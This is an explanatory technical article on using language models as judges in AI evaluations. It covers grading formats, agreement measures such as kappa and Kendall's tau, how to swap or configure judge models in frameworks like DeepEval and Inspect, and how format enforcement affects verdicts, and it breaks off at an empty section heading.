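# Choosing the language model that grades an AI evaluation, and comparing results across judges

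## How a language model grades another model's answers

An AI evaluation gives a language model a set of questions or tasks and scores the answers. When the answers are free text, another language model often does the scoring. Researchers call this method "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines it as the use of such models "as graders of evaluations, rather than human graders". The model that grades is called the judge, and the model or system whose answers it grades is called the candidate.

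Benchmarks and evaluation software often come with a default judge that researchers can replace. They may want a cheaper model or one that runs on their own machines, or the original may no longer be available. It is unclear how comparable the new judge's scores are with the old ones.

### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, but a request such as "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" has thousands of good answers, which makes responses hard for a program to mark. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer, so a correct explanation that uses different words scores badly.

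People can grade such answers, but this is slow and expensive. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) used human ratings of 1,200 sentences for sentiment or toxicity. Ten or fifteen annotators, paid an average of £9.95 an hour, rated each sentence, for a total of about 15,000 ratings of short, simple items. A developer who wants to test a new version of a system every week, on long answers, can rarely afford this.

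### One item from question to score

*Model Grading*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), documents the typical sequence that the institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, follows. For example, a dataset might pair the question "What is the capital of France?" with the grading criterion that the answer should name Paris. The candidate receives only the question and might reply, "That would be Paris, on the Seine."

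Inspect then fills in a template, the grading prompt, with the question, the candidate's answer and the criterion. The prompt ends with standard instructions for the judge to reason first and finish with "GRADE: C" for correct or "GRADE: I" for incorrect. The judge replies in ordinary text, perhaps two sentences of reasoning followed by the grade. A parser, here a search pattern, extracts the last grade from that text. Inspect converts the grades into numbers and averages them over all the items to get the accuracy figure reported in a paper or on a leaderboard. If the parser finds no grade, Inspect leaves the item unscored and excludes it from the average, so if five replies on a 100-question test have no grade, the average covers only 95 questions.

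The judge is therefore one part of a grading pipeline. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe the whole pipeline as a measuring instrument that is itself partly a model. They point out that when a score moves after a change of judge, the new judge may be more capable, biased in a different way, or weak on a different part of the benchmark. The pipeline may also have parsed or combined the new judge's replies differently. We can't tell from the score alone which of these explanations is correct.

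### Four grading formats

The grading prompt can present the judge's task in several formats, and the format affects what can change in the results when a different judge is used. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the first three formats below.

In single-answer scoring, the judge sees one question and one answer and gives the answer a score. Zheng and colleagues wrote a prompt that instructs the judge to rate the answer from 1 to 10 based on its helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The prompt does not define the difference between a 6 and a 7, so what each score means depends on the judge.

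In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two candidates' answers to the same question and outputs "A", "B" or "tie". If the question is why the sky is blue, and answer A says that air scatters blue light more than red while answer B says that the sky reflects the sea, the verdict should be "A". Judges tend to favour one position, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, with the order swapped the second time. Comparing every pair also quickly becomes expensive as the number of candidates grows, since six candidates make 15 pairs and 28 make 378.

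A judge can grade an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff used this format for hard exam questions. Each judge received the question, the candidate's answer and the verified answer, and returned true or false in JSON, a text format that programs can read. If the reference is "1889" and the candidate wrote "the tower opened in 1889", the verdict is true. A reference helps most when the judge might otherwise accept the candidate's mistake. In a small test on ten maths questions, each graded in both answer orders, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. This fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved the problem separately and was then given its own solution as the reference.

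In rubric grading, the judge scores answers against written levels instead of its own scale. If the question is why the sky is blue, a rubric might give two points to an answer that says air scatters blue light more than red, one point to an answer that mentions scattering but not the difference between colours, and none to anything else. The International Network's guide recommends that domain experts help write the levels. Inspect's criterion field can hold a reference answer or a short rubric.

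In the paper that did most to spread the method, Zheng and colleagues gave an early warning about changing judges. They expected absolute scores to "fluctuate more than relative pairwise results if the judge model changes" and offered this as a reason to be careful with single-answer scoring, but they did not test it.

### MT-Bench and the GPT-4 default

In March 2023, several of the same researchers had used OpenAI's GPT-4 to grade Vicuna, an open chatbot they had trained. The fuller study, in June, introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. It compared GPT-4's verdicts with about 3,000 votes from 58 expert annotators, mostly graduate students. When ties were excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert 85% of the time, and two human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.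 Random guessing would give 50% agreement without ties and 33% with them.

This result gave other researchers a reason to use GPT-4 in place of human graders. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post by the group behind the benchmark, added GPT-4's scores for 28 models to a public leaderboard and released a script that anyone could use to have GPT-4 grade a new model. According to the post, GPT-4 grading had already become popular in other work. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a later benchmark, built from hard user prompts, in which GPT-4 compared each candidate model's answer with a baseline answer written by another version of GPT-4.

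Researchers continued to use OpenAI models as judges after newer models replaced GPT-4. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found judges from OpenAI's GPT family in 36 of 49 studies, and 27 of the studies used no other family. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) names GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4, as its default judge. Inspect, by contrast, has the candidate model grade its own answers unless the researcher names a judge.

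### Four levels at which judges can match

Two judges can be comparable in a strong sense or a weak one. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a study that graded 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers with five judges, treat verdicts, system rankings and conclusions separately. Absolute scores need a level of their own, which makes four:

- **Verdict:** the judges give the same decision on each item.
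- **Score:** they give each candidate the same overall mark.
- **Ranking:** they put the candidates in the same order.
- **Conclusion:** they support the same claim about which of two systems is better.

An invented example separates the second level from the third. Two judges grade the same answers from three systems:

| System | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 55 |
| C | 60 | 45 |

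Both judges rank the systems in the same order with the same gaps between them, but judge 2 scores every system 15 points lower. A researcher who compares scores from only one judge will reach the same conclusion with either. But if someone grades A with judge 2, gets 65, and compares it with the 70 that an earlier paper reported for B with judge 1, B will look better even though both judges score A higher. The choice of judge also matters when there is a fixed pass mark. At 60, all three systems pass with judge 1 and only A passes with judge 2. The International Network advises evaluators to keep scoring criteria, rubrics and graders the same for every model they compare, which prevents mistakes like the one in the comparison of A and B.

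Two judges can also give the same overall score while disagreeing on individual answers. Suppose each judge passes 70 of 100 answers, but they have no failed answers in common. Both scores are 70%, yet the judges disagree on 60 answers. If the judges agreed on every answer, their scores would match, and so would the rankings and conclusions based on them.

A ranking puts one system first however small its lead, but Han and Kim count a pairwise result as a conclusion only if the win rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%, the usual test for statistical significance. Over 100 comparisons without ties, a 60% win rate just passes the test and a 55% win rate fails. If one judge gives a system a 60% win rate and another gives it 55%, both rank that system first, but only the first judge's result supports the conclusion that it is better.

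The 2023 leaderboard has one such close result. GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5-turbo an average mark of 7.94 and Claude-v1 7.90, a difference of about six points in total over 160 graded turns. Human voters on the same leaderboard, who judged answers to different questions, favored Claude-v1 by 48 rating points.

### Measuring agreement

The plainest measure of agreement on verdicts is the percentage of items on which two judges match. It flatters judges who give the same verdict most of the time. If each judge passes 90% of answers at random, they will still match on 82% of them: 81% where both pass and 1% where both fail. Cohen's kappa removes this chance component:

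$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts, and $p_e$ is the share that chance would produce, given how often each judge uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less. The two judges above that failed different sets of 30 answers have a kappa of about −0.43.

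Correcting for chance agreement can greatly lower the measured agreement between judges. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* reports that pairs of its three judges agreed on an average of 89.4% of verdicts about answer accuracy. After correcting for chance, that would be a kappa of about 0.79 if each judge passed half of the answers, but only about 0.41 if each passed 90%.

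The usual measure of agreement between two judges' rankings is a rank correlation. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of systems that both judges put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Nine systems make 36 pairs. If the judges order two of those pairs differently, tau is 0.89, and if they order six differently, it is 0.67. Spearman's rho is based on how many places each system moves between the two rankings, and it weights large moves more heavily. When there are few systems, a small change in order can shift both measures a lot. With three systems, one swap of neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.33 and rho from 1 to 0.5.

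Pairwise verdicts need one more step before there is any ranking to compare. The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a positive number, its strength $s$, and assumes that system $i$ beats system $j$ with probability

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

In a Bradley–Terry ranking, a system of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Software searches for the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most probable, and sorts the systems by them. Not every pair has to be compared, as long as chains of comparisons connect all the systems. Only the ratios between strengths matter, since multiplying every strength by ten changes no prediction. Two rankings can therefore show whether the judges agree on the order of the systems and the relative gaps between them, but the rankings have no absolute level to compare.

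### Agreement and accuracy

All of these measures compare one grader with another, and two graders can agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose 20 of 100 answers repeat a popular misconception. If neither judge recognizes the misconception and both pass every answer, they agree on all 100 but are wrong on 20. The healthcare review argues that this is a particular danger when the judge and candidate belong to the same model family, because they share training data and therefore gaps in knowledge. By this argument, a GPT judge will pass the clinical errors that GPT models systematically miss.

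Researchers sometimes treat agreement between judges as proof of quality. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* concludes that its framework gives "reliable and reproducible results" because its three judges, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Meta's Llama 4, agree. Their agreement is good evidence that the results are reproducible, at least with those judges, but showing that the results are reliable requires a comparison with something other than more judges. The paper adapts two grading prompts that earlier work had checked against human annotation, but the check of one prompt used a Llama-8B model as the judge, so it is better evidence for the prompt than for the new judges.

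Han and Kim cite a starker case from Arena, where users vote between two anonymous chatbots' answers. Twelve models judged 1,460 of these contests. Even when all twelve picked the same answer, the human voter had picked it only 60.6% of the time. A bias shared by the twelve judges may explain part of this disagreement, but each contest also has only one human vote. If that user preferred the answer most readers would think worse, twelve good judges will all disagree with the vote.

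Human labels are an imperfect reference even when experts supply them. The experts in the MT-Bench study disagreed with each other on about a fifth of non-tied votes. When annotators saw GPT-4's reasoning for a judgment that differed from their own, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Agreement also depends on the subject. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found an agreement of 0.86 for sentiment but 0.68 for toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that handles many raters.

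Disagreement among human annotators limits what a comparison with their labels can establish. Yang and colleagues estimated this limit by checking each annotator against the others. On one set of pairwise judgments, the human kappa was 0.920 and the best judge scored 0.753, so it had room to improve. On a set of technical questions with three-level marks, the human kappa was 0.562 and the best judge scored 0.620. Once a judge agrees with the labels more than the annotators agree with each other, a further rise in agreement is weak evidence of better grading.

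Averaging over many votes removes much of the noise, so human labels are a better guide to which system people prefer than to whether one verdict is right. When systems are close, though, a few votes can still change the ranking. Huang et al. (2026) report in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which model ranks first on Chatbot Arena. Rankings from MT-Bench votes were more robust, which they attribute to its expert annotators and carefully written questions.

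The International Network tells evaluators to validate a judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and there is no obvious substitute. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of language-technology papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used a model as judge had explicitly checked it against human judgements.

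## What a framework needs in order to use another provider's model as judge

To use a different judge, an evaluation framework has to send its grading prompts to another model and read the replies. It needs the model's name, the address of the server that runs it and, usually, a key that identifies the account to charge. It also needs an integration, the code that formats the prompt for the provider and extracts the text from the reply. Frameworks come with integrations for many providers, so changing the judge may take one line. If none fits, the researcher has to write one.

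### Default judges

DeepEval, a Python library for testing applications built on language models, uses OpenAI's gpt-5.4 as its default judge, according to DeepEval's *OpenAI*, a page on configuring OpenAI models. Documentation from Confident AI, the company behind the library, names an earlier default, GPT-4o. Two papers that both report using "DeepEval's default judge" may therefore have used different models. Even knowing the version of DeepEval isn't enough to identify the judge, because the library first looks for a model name in an environment variable, a setting stored outside the program, and uses gpt-5.4 only if it finds none.

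Opik, an evaluation tool from Comet, uses OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano as its default judge, according to Comet's *Custom model*. The built-in judges in MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning work, default to a model hosted by Databricks when they run on that company's platform. The default can also depend on how a researcher calls a metric. Databricks lets users run DeepEval's metrics through MLflow, but they must then name a model, even for a metric that defaults to gpt-5.4 when run directly in DeepEval.

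Some frameworks have no default judge. Hugging Face's *Metrics* lists the judge's name as a required argument in Lighteval, the company's evaluation toolkit. Users of NVIDIA's NeMo Evaluator need a judge's address before they start, according to NVIDIA's *Evaluate with LLM-as-a-Judge*. Having to specify a judge is slightly less convenient, but it puts the judge's identity in the code or configuration, where other researchers can find it.

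### Naming another supported model

If the framework has an integration for the provider, the researcher only has to name the model and supply an API key. In DeepEval, adding `model="gpt-4.1"` to a metric replaces the default with another OpenAI model. Opik's metrics take the same argument.

DeepEval also has commands that change the judge for every metric. Its *Introduction to LLM Evaluation Metrics* gives commands for Gemini, for OpenAI models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and for Ollama, a program that runs models on the user's own computer. The Ollama and Azure settings last until the user runs a matching "unset" command, so someone who switches to a small local model to save money on a trial run and forgets to switch back will grade the final run with it too.

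Inspect has integrations for 25 providers and local model runners. UK AISI's *Model Providers* describes how to set up each one. To use a Claude model, for example, the researcher installs Anthropic's Python package and stores an Anthropic API key in an environment variable. A command-line option such as `--model-role grader=anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-5` then makes that model the judge.

Some services don't accept another provider's model as judge. OpenAI, for example, runs graders on its own servers. The fields that define a grader, listed in OpenAI's *Graders*, include the model's name but not the address of another company's server, so a researcher who wants a judge from another provider has to run the grading elsewhere. The grader that assigns labels accepts only models that support structured output.

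### Using an OpenAI-compatible address

Many companies and local servers accept requests in OpenAI's format, and developers call these servers "OpenAI-compatible". A request in this format contains the model's name and a list of messages, and the reply has its text in a fixed place. Code written for OpenAI's models can therefore work with another company's model if the researcher changes the address, the API key and the model's name.

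Arize, which makes the evaluation tool Phoenix, gives an example in which the judge is an open-weight Qwen3 model hosted by Fireworks AI. The provider setting is still "openai" because it selects the client code Phoenix uses. To identify the judge from the configuration, a reader has to check the model name and address. Phoenix keeps the connection details separate from the grading template, so changing the judge does not require changing the template.

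To use another provider's model as judge in Opik, the researcher sets the environment variables `OPENAI_API_KEY` and `OPENAI_BASE_URL` to that provider's key and address, and adds `openai/` before the model's name. Other OpenAI integrations read variables with the same names, so if the program also calls an OpenAI model as the candidate, those requests may go to the new address too, where they will fail or reach the wrong model. Inspect avoids this conflict by giving each compatible provider its own pair of variables. For example, it reads `DEEPSEEK_API_KEY` and `DEEPSEEK_BASE_URL` for a model named `openai-api/deepseek/deepseek-flash`.

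OpenCompass, an open-source evaluation platform, has three variables just for the judge: `OC_JUDGE_MODEL`, `OC_JUDGE_API_KEY` and `OC_JUDGE_API_BASE`. Its *LLM as Judge Evaluation* warns that they have no effect if a configuration file sets the judge. A researcher who puts a new judge in the variables but leaves an old configuration file in place will get scores from the old judge, possibly without realizing it.

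In Lighteval, the researcher gives the judge's name, a "backend" and, where necessary, an address. The backend determines how Lighteval reaches the model. For example, `openai` sends requests to a server, while `transformers` loads the model on the researcher's own hardware. The configuration file described in Hugging Face's *Using LiteLLM as Backend* also has fields for a model name, address and key, but these are for the model under test, so changing them does not change the judge.

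Servers compatible with OpenAI's API may not support all of its features. Inspect, for instance, has a workaround for servers that cannot handle tool calls, which are a model's requests to run a function. For a judge, structured output is the feature most likely to matter, because some frameworks rely on it to read the verdict.

### Using a routing library

LiteLLM is a library that translates requests in OpenAI's format into the formats other providers use. The researcher writes the provider's name before the model's, as in `anthropic/claude-3-opus`, and LiteLLM sends the request to that provider. Opik uses LiteLLM for its judges by default, and DeepEval and Lighteval offer it as an option.

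The errors on this route are mostly easy to fix. Arize's troubleshooting advice lists two: LiteLLM rejects a model name that has no provider prefix, and the provider rejects a key that belongs to another company. The second error is more likely with DeepEval. DeepEval's *LiteLLM* explains that if the researcher passes no key, DeepEval tries five environment variables in a fixed order, with OpenAI's before Anthropic's. On a computer that has only those two keys, a request to Claude would go out with the OpenAI key unless the researcher passed the Anthropic key explicitly.

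Calling the same model through a different integration can also change the settings it receives. If the researcher doesn't choose a temperature, which controls how random the replies are, DeepEval's OpenAI integration sets it to 0. Its LiteLLM integration sends no temperature, so the provider's default applies. The same OpenAI model could therefore grade less consistently through the LiteLLM integration than through the OpenAI one.

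LiteLLM can also run as a proxy, a server between the framework and the providers. An organization can store its provider keys there and give researchers a single address. The proxy's operator chooses the model names that researchers see, which may differ from the providers' names. If a log lists the judge as "pillow", a name from UK AISI's documentation, a reader can identify the model only from the proxy's configuration. If the operator later assigns that name to a different model, the judge changes even though the evaluation code stays the same.

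According to UK AISI, OpenRouter, a commercial service that forwards requests to many model hosts, may send requests for one model to several hosts. Inspect requests the same host for all calls on a test item, but different items can still go to different hosts. Hosts may run an open-weight model at different numerical precision, which can alter its replies. A researcher can rule this out by telling OpenRouter to use one host and not to fall back on others.

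In some configurations, a second model grades part of the test. Anthropic's newer Claude models have filters that can refuse a request, and Inspect has an optional setting that sends refused requests to another Claude model. With this setting on, a safety evaluation could have one judge for ordinary answers and another for the most dangerous ones. Inspect's logs record these switches between models.

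DeepEval has an optional hybrid mode in which Jev, a model that returns probabilities rather than text, makes the grading decisions. If a request to Jev fails, the ordinary language-model judge makes that decision instead, so here too one average can contain verdicts from two judges.

### Writing a judge class for DeepEval

When none of the existing integrations fits, the researcher has to write a class, which is a template for a software object. Its methods are the functions that other code can call on that object. DeepEval's metrics call a few methods with fixed names, so they can use any model for which someone has written those methods. According to DeepEval's *Using Custom LLMs for Evaluation*, the new class must inherit from `DeepEvalBaseLLM`, DeepEval's general class for judges, and define four methods.

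`load_model()` returns either a model in the computer's memory or a client that sends requests to a provider. In DeepEval's examples, the program prepares this object once, when it creates the judge, and `load_model()` only returns it. Because `generate()` calls `load_model()` for every prompt, putting the loading code inside `load_model()` would make the program reload a local model's billions of parameters each time.

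`generate()` takes the grading prompt and returns the judge's reply as plain text. Providers usually return the reply with other information, such as the number of tokens used, which `generate()` has to remove. Some software for running local models returns the prompt and the reply as one text. If the prompt contains a sample verdict and `generate()` doesn't remove it, the parser may read the sample as the judge's decision. DeepEval's first example, a local Llama model, returns the combined text unchanged, although a later version of the same example cuts off the prompt.

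`a_generate()` does the same job asynchronously, so the program can send other requests while it waits for a reply. A researcher can't leave this method out, because some of DeepEval's metrics run asynchronously by default. DeepEval accepts a version that only calls `generate()`, but this loses the speed gain. If each of 200 grading requests takes three seconds, they take ten minutes one after another and one minute if ten run at a time.

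`get_model_name()`, the simplest method, returns a name for the judge. The researcher types this name by hand, separately from the code that selects the model, so it can be wrong without stopping the evaluation. In DeepEval's own guide, one example uses Gemini 2.5 Flash but returns "Gemini 1.5 Flash", and an example for Amazon's cloud service returns "Custom Azure OpenAI Model". Anyone who copies these examples and relies on the name to identify the judge will report the wrong model.

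The last part of the contract is `schema`, an optional argument to `generate()` and `a_generate()` that lists the fields a reply must contain, such as a verdict and a reason. When a metric supplies a schema, the method must return an object containing those fields instead of plain text. The researcher chooses how to get the model to comply, and DeepEval suggests two libraries for this.

Without the schema argument, DeepEval can only ask for JSON in the prompt and try to parse the reply. Smaller models often get the format wrong. When they do, DeepEval stops the whole evaluation with an error that ends "Please use a better evaluation model." This advice can be misleading, because a model that fails to produce valid JSON may still be able to judge the answers if its output is forced into the right format.

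DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent about the schema argument. The rules in the custom model guide make it optional, but some of the guide's examples require it, so calling those without a schema would fail. The introduction to metrics still has an older rule that `generate()` must accept only the prompt. A judge written to that rule works only as long as the model produces valid JSON on its own.

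Opik similarly requires a class that stores the model's name and has two methods, one that returns the model's answer to a prompt as text and one that returns the provider's full reply. Comet's example for an OpenAI-compatible service is about 30 lines of Python.

### Writing a provider class for Inspect

Inspect requires more because the same class can serve the candidate, the judge and any other model in an evaluation. A candidate may hold a long conversation and use tools, while a judge usually answers one prompt. UK AISI's *Model APIs* describes `ModelAPI`, the class that every integration inherits from.

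When Inspect creates the model, it passes in the model's name, an address, a key and any extra arguments from the user. The new class hands the standard values to `ModelAPI` and normally sets up the provider's client. After that, most of the work happens in `generate()`, which receives four things:

- the conversation, as a list of messages
- the tools that the model may use
- a rule about whether it must use one
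- settings such as the temperature and the maximum length of the reply

The method has to convert all of these into the provider's own format, send the request, and convert the reply into Inspect's `ModelOutput` format. Some providers don't accept two user messages in a row, so `ModelAPI` has an option to merge them. `generate()` also has to pass on the researcher's settings. If the researcher asks for a temperature of 0, for example, and `generate()` does not pass it on, the provider will use its own default.

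Evaluations send many requests in a short time, and providers reject some of them when an account exceeds its limit. Inspect calls `should_retry()` to check whether an error is temporary. The method returns false by default, so a new integration has to override it to specify which errors justify a retry. Otherwise, it will treat a brief rate limit as a failed request.

Inspect also limits how many requests run at once. The limit is ten unless the integration or the user changes it, according to UK AISI's *Using Models*. The `connection_key()` method determines which requests count towards the same limit. If it returns the account's key, models share a limit only if they use the same account. This is useful when the judge and candidate come from the same provider, because grading requests then compete with the candidate's.

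By default, `generate()` returns only the converted reply, but it can also return a `ModelCall`, a copy of the raw request and response that Inspect stores in the log of each test item. A filter can remove bulky material such as images from this copy. A researcher can use the copy to check exactly what the new judge received, including whether the request included the temperature setting and whether the conversion changed the grading prompt. UK AISI makes returning a `ModelCall` optional, but it is worth the few extra lines of code for a new judge.

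Finally, the author has to register the integration with Inspect by writing a short function, marked with `@modelapi(name="custom")`, that returns the class. UK AISI recommends putting this function in a separate file so that Inspect loads the provider's software only when someone uses the integration. If the integration is part of a published package, the package's settings must also point to it. A user can then write `custom/my-model` wherever Inspect expects a model's name, including in the setting that selects the judge.

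| | DeepEval (`DeepEvalBaseLLM`) | Inspect (`ModelAPI`) |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the model | Judge | Candidate, judge or any other role |
| What `generate()` receives | A prompt and, optionally, a schema | Messages, tools, a tool rule and settings |
| What `generate()` returns | Text, or an object that fits the schema | A `ModelOutput`, optionally with the raw request and response |
| Settings such as temperature | The author writes them into the class | Inspect passes them with each request |
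| Parallel requests | `a_generate()` | An asynchronous `generate()`, with adjustable limits |
| Temporary errors | No method in the contract | `should_retry()`, which returns "no" by default |
| How the framework finds the model | The researcher passes the object to a metric | The author registers a provider name |

For someone who only needs a judge, DeepEval's class is much quicker to write. But its contract doesn't cover retries or a record of the raw requests, so a careful author has to add them. Inspect's class takes longer to write but makes it easier to tell whether an odd score came from the judge or the connection.

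Either kind of class needs maintenance, because providers change their services. UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) has several examples from October 2026 alone. Requests to Perplexity's models failed after the company moved the models to a different interface, and version 2.0 of Anthropic's Python package broke Inspect's Anthropic integration. UK AISI fixed both in its 21 October release.

Ready-made integrations can contain bugs too. DeepEval's *2025* (2025), a page of release notes, includes a fix for one that could set a local judge's address to a true-or-false value. Users of a built-in integration get such fixes by updating the framework, while someone who has written a private integration has to find and fix the bugs themselves.

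### How Inspect chooses the judge

Once Inspect can reach a model, the researcher still has to make sure that Inspect uses it as the judge. UK AISI explains that Inspect's standard grading functions look for a judge in three places. If the evaluation's code names a model for the grading function, Inspect uses that model. Otherwise, it looks for a model in the "grader" role, which the user can set in the code or on the command line. If it finds none, it uses the candidate as the judge.

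Because of this order, an attempt to change the judge can fail. Suppose a benchmark's grading function contains `model="openai/gpt-6-luna"`. A researcher who runs the benchmark with `--model-role grader=anthropic/claude-sonnet-5-5` will still get verdicts from GPT-6 Luna, because the model named in the code takes precedence. To change the judge, the researcher has to replace or remove that name.

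The final fallback is more troublesome because it lets a model grade its own answers without anyone deciding that it should. An introductory example from UK AISI uses the grading function without naming a judge. A beginner who runs this example will see a normal accuracy figure without needing a second key or further setup, so nothing prompts them to ask which model did the grading.

When a researcher tests several candidates in one run and leaves the grader role empty, each candidate grades its own answers. This makes their scores hard to compare even if models don't favor their own answers, because some judges are stricter than others. Suppose models A and B each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. A is strict and fails five of its own correct answers, so it scores 65%. B is lenient and passes ten of its own wrong answers, so it scores 80%, which puts it 15 points ahead of A solely because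 of the grading.

A researcher can prevent this by passing `ModelRole("grader", required=True)` to the grading function as its `model_role`. Inspect then raises an error if nobody has assigned a grader. Researchers who write their own grading functions can instead give the role a fixed default, as in `get_model(role="grader", default="openai/gpt-6-luna")`. Everyone who runs the benchmark then gets the same judge unless they choose another. According to its documentation, evalthat, an evaluation package for R, excludes models from grading their own answers by default.

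A custom grading function can also use the wrong judge if it looks up the grader role too early. Inspect assigns a model to that role when the evaluation starts, and UK AISI warns that the role is not yet visible to code that runs earlier, while Python is still setting up the task. The lookup can then fall back to the default model even though the researcher named a judge correctly. Placing the lookup inside the function that scores each answer avoids this.

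Inspect's logs include the assigned roles and show them beside each model request. Before running a full evaluation with a new judge, a researcher can grade a few answers and check the log to see which model received the grading prompts. This check would reveal an ignored command-line option, a premature lookup or a candidate grading itself. If requests go through a proxy, the log may contain only the name the proxy's operator gave the model, so the researcher should also check the proxy's configuration.

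## How prompts, parsers and settings change a substituted judge's scores

Even when grading prompts reach the right model, a new integration can change the scores. The judge's reply has to be in a format the parser can read, fit within a length limit and get past the provider's safety filters. If the reply doesn't meet all of these requirements, the framework may drop the item or give it a default score, often without an error message.

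### Asking for a format

Grading prompts specify a format for the verdict, and models differ in how closely they follow it. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), only 5,686 of 7,200 replies contained the requested JSON and nothing else. A parser that accepted only such replies would have lost about a fifth of the verdicts. The study's parser recovered all of them by also searching for JSON inside longer text and, if that failed, for the verdict itself.

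The judge in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) returned valid JSON in at least 99.99% of 486,620 grading calls. A developer whose default judge is this reliable has little reason to write a tolerant parser, so parsing failures may appear only when someone changes the judge. Even a well-known commercial model can return malformed JSON. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro left out closing brackets and put stray spaces in field names, while most open models with at least 1.5 billion parameters included the requested JSON somewhere in their replies.

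### Two ways to enforce a format

DeepEval's guide offers two cures for the invalid JSON that stops an evaluation.

The first, for models running on the researcher's own hardware, is a library called lm-format-enforcer, which uses constrained decoding. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The library blocks the tokens that would break the format, and the model chooses from the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the formula. If $V$ is the set of allowed tokens at some step, the probability of an allowed token $s$ becomes

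$$P_C(s) = \frac{P(s)}{\sum_{s' \in V} P(s')}$$

and every other token gets zero. Suppose a judge reaches the verdict field with a probability of 0.45 for "correct", 0.35 for "partial" and 0.20 for "incorrect", each a single token. If the schema allows only "correct" and "incorrect", their probabilities rise to 0.69 and 0.31. The reply will now parse, but the "partial" verdicts have become passes and fails.

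The second fix is Instructor, a library that also works with models behind a provider's API, where the researcher can't block tokens. It prompts the model for the schema's fields, checks the reply, and can prompt it again if a field is missing or has the wrong type. This client-side validation doesn't restrict the model's choice of words, but it can take several calls, and the recorded verdict may come from a second or third attempt.

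Many providers now offer constrained decoding on their own servers. *ClaimDB* (2026) warns that some agent frameworks only imitate it by telling the model to call a tool, an instruction the model can ignore. The paper also notes that a constrained model always returns a valid label, so even random guessing among three labels is right a third of the time. A perfect parse rate is therefore not evidence that the judge grades well.

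### Effects of structured output on judgment

According to Vaugrante and Hagendorff's summary, Tam and colleagues found in 2024 that requiring models to answer in JSON hurt their open-ended reasoning but left classification unaffected or improved it. The models Tam's team tested are now old, and newer studies disagree about what causes the drop in reasoning performance.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on maths, science, logic and writing. For the six open-weight models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy on the reasoning tasks by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it during decoding lowered accuracy by about 1.6 more. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast showed no loss of accuracy on average. Nguyen and colleagues also trace most of the loss to the prompt. When they kept the prompt and expected format the same, constrained decoding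 matched or beat unconstrained decoding across their eleven models.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the reverse with three open models on 200 maths questions. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing JSON lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 1.2 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 25.3. One benchmark and one badly affected model are weak evidence about the general cause. But they are a good reason to test a particular judge, especially since DeepEval's example of constrained decoding uses Llama-3 8B, a close relative of Llama-3.1-8B.

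Enforcing a schema doesn't always improve the format either. In a 115-item test in *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), sending the schema to the provider lowered GPT-5.4's pass rate on the JSON check from 86.9% to 80.8%, while two Gemini models improved.

All these studies measured how well models solve problems or extract data, and grading may be different. The closest evidence on judges comes from *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), in which four judges compared chatbots' answers. Enforcing a schema nearly eliminated parse failures, but Ayyagari accepts that it could also have changed the verdicts. The judges' verdicts varied between repeated runs in a similar way without a schema, but this is only indirect evidence that the schema didn't change them.

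Letting the judge reason before it gives a verdict is a sensible precaution. Lee and colleagues found that separating reasoning from formatting recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a schema, the explanation field should come before the verdict field, as in Ayyagari's. If the verdict comes first, a judge that does no hidden reasoning has to give it before working through the answer.

### Replies that run out of room

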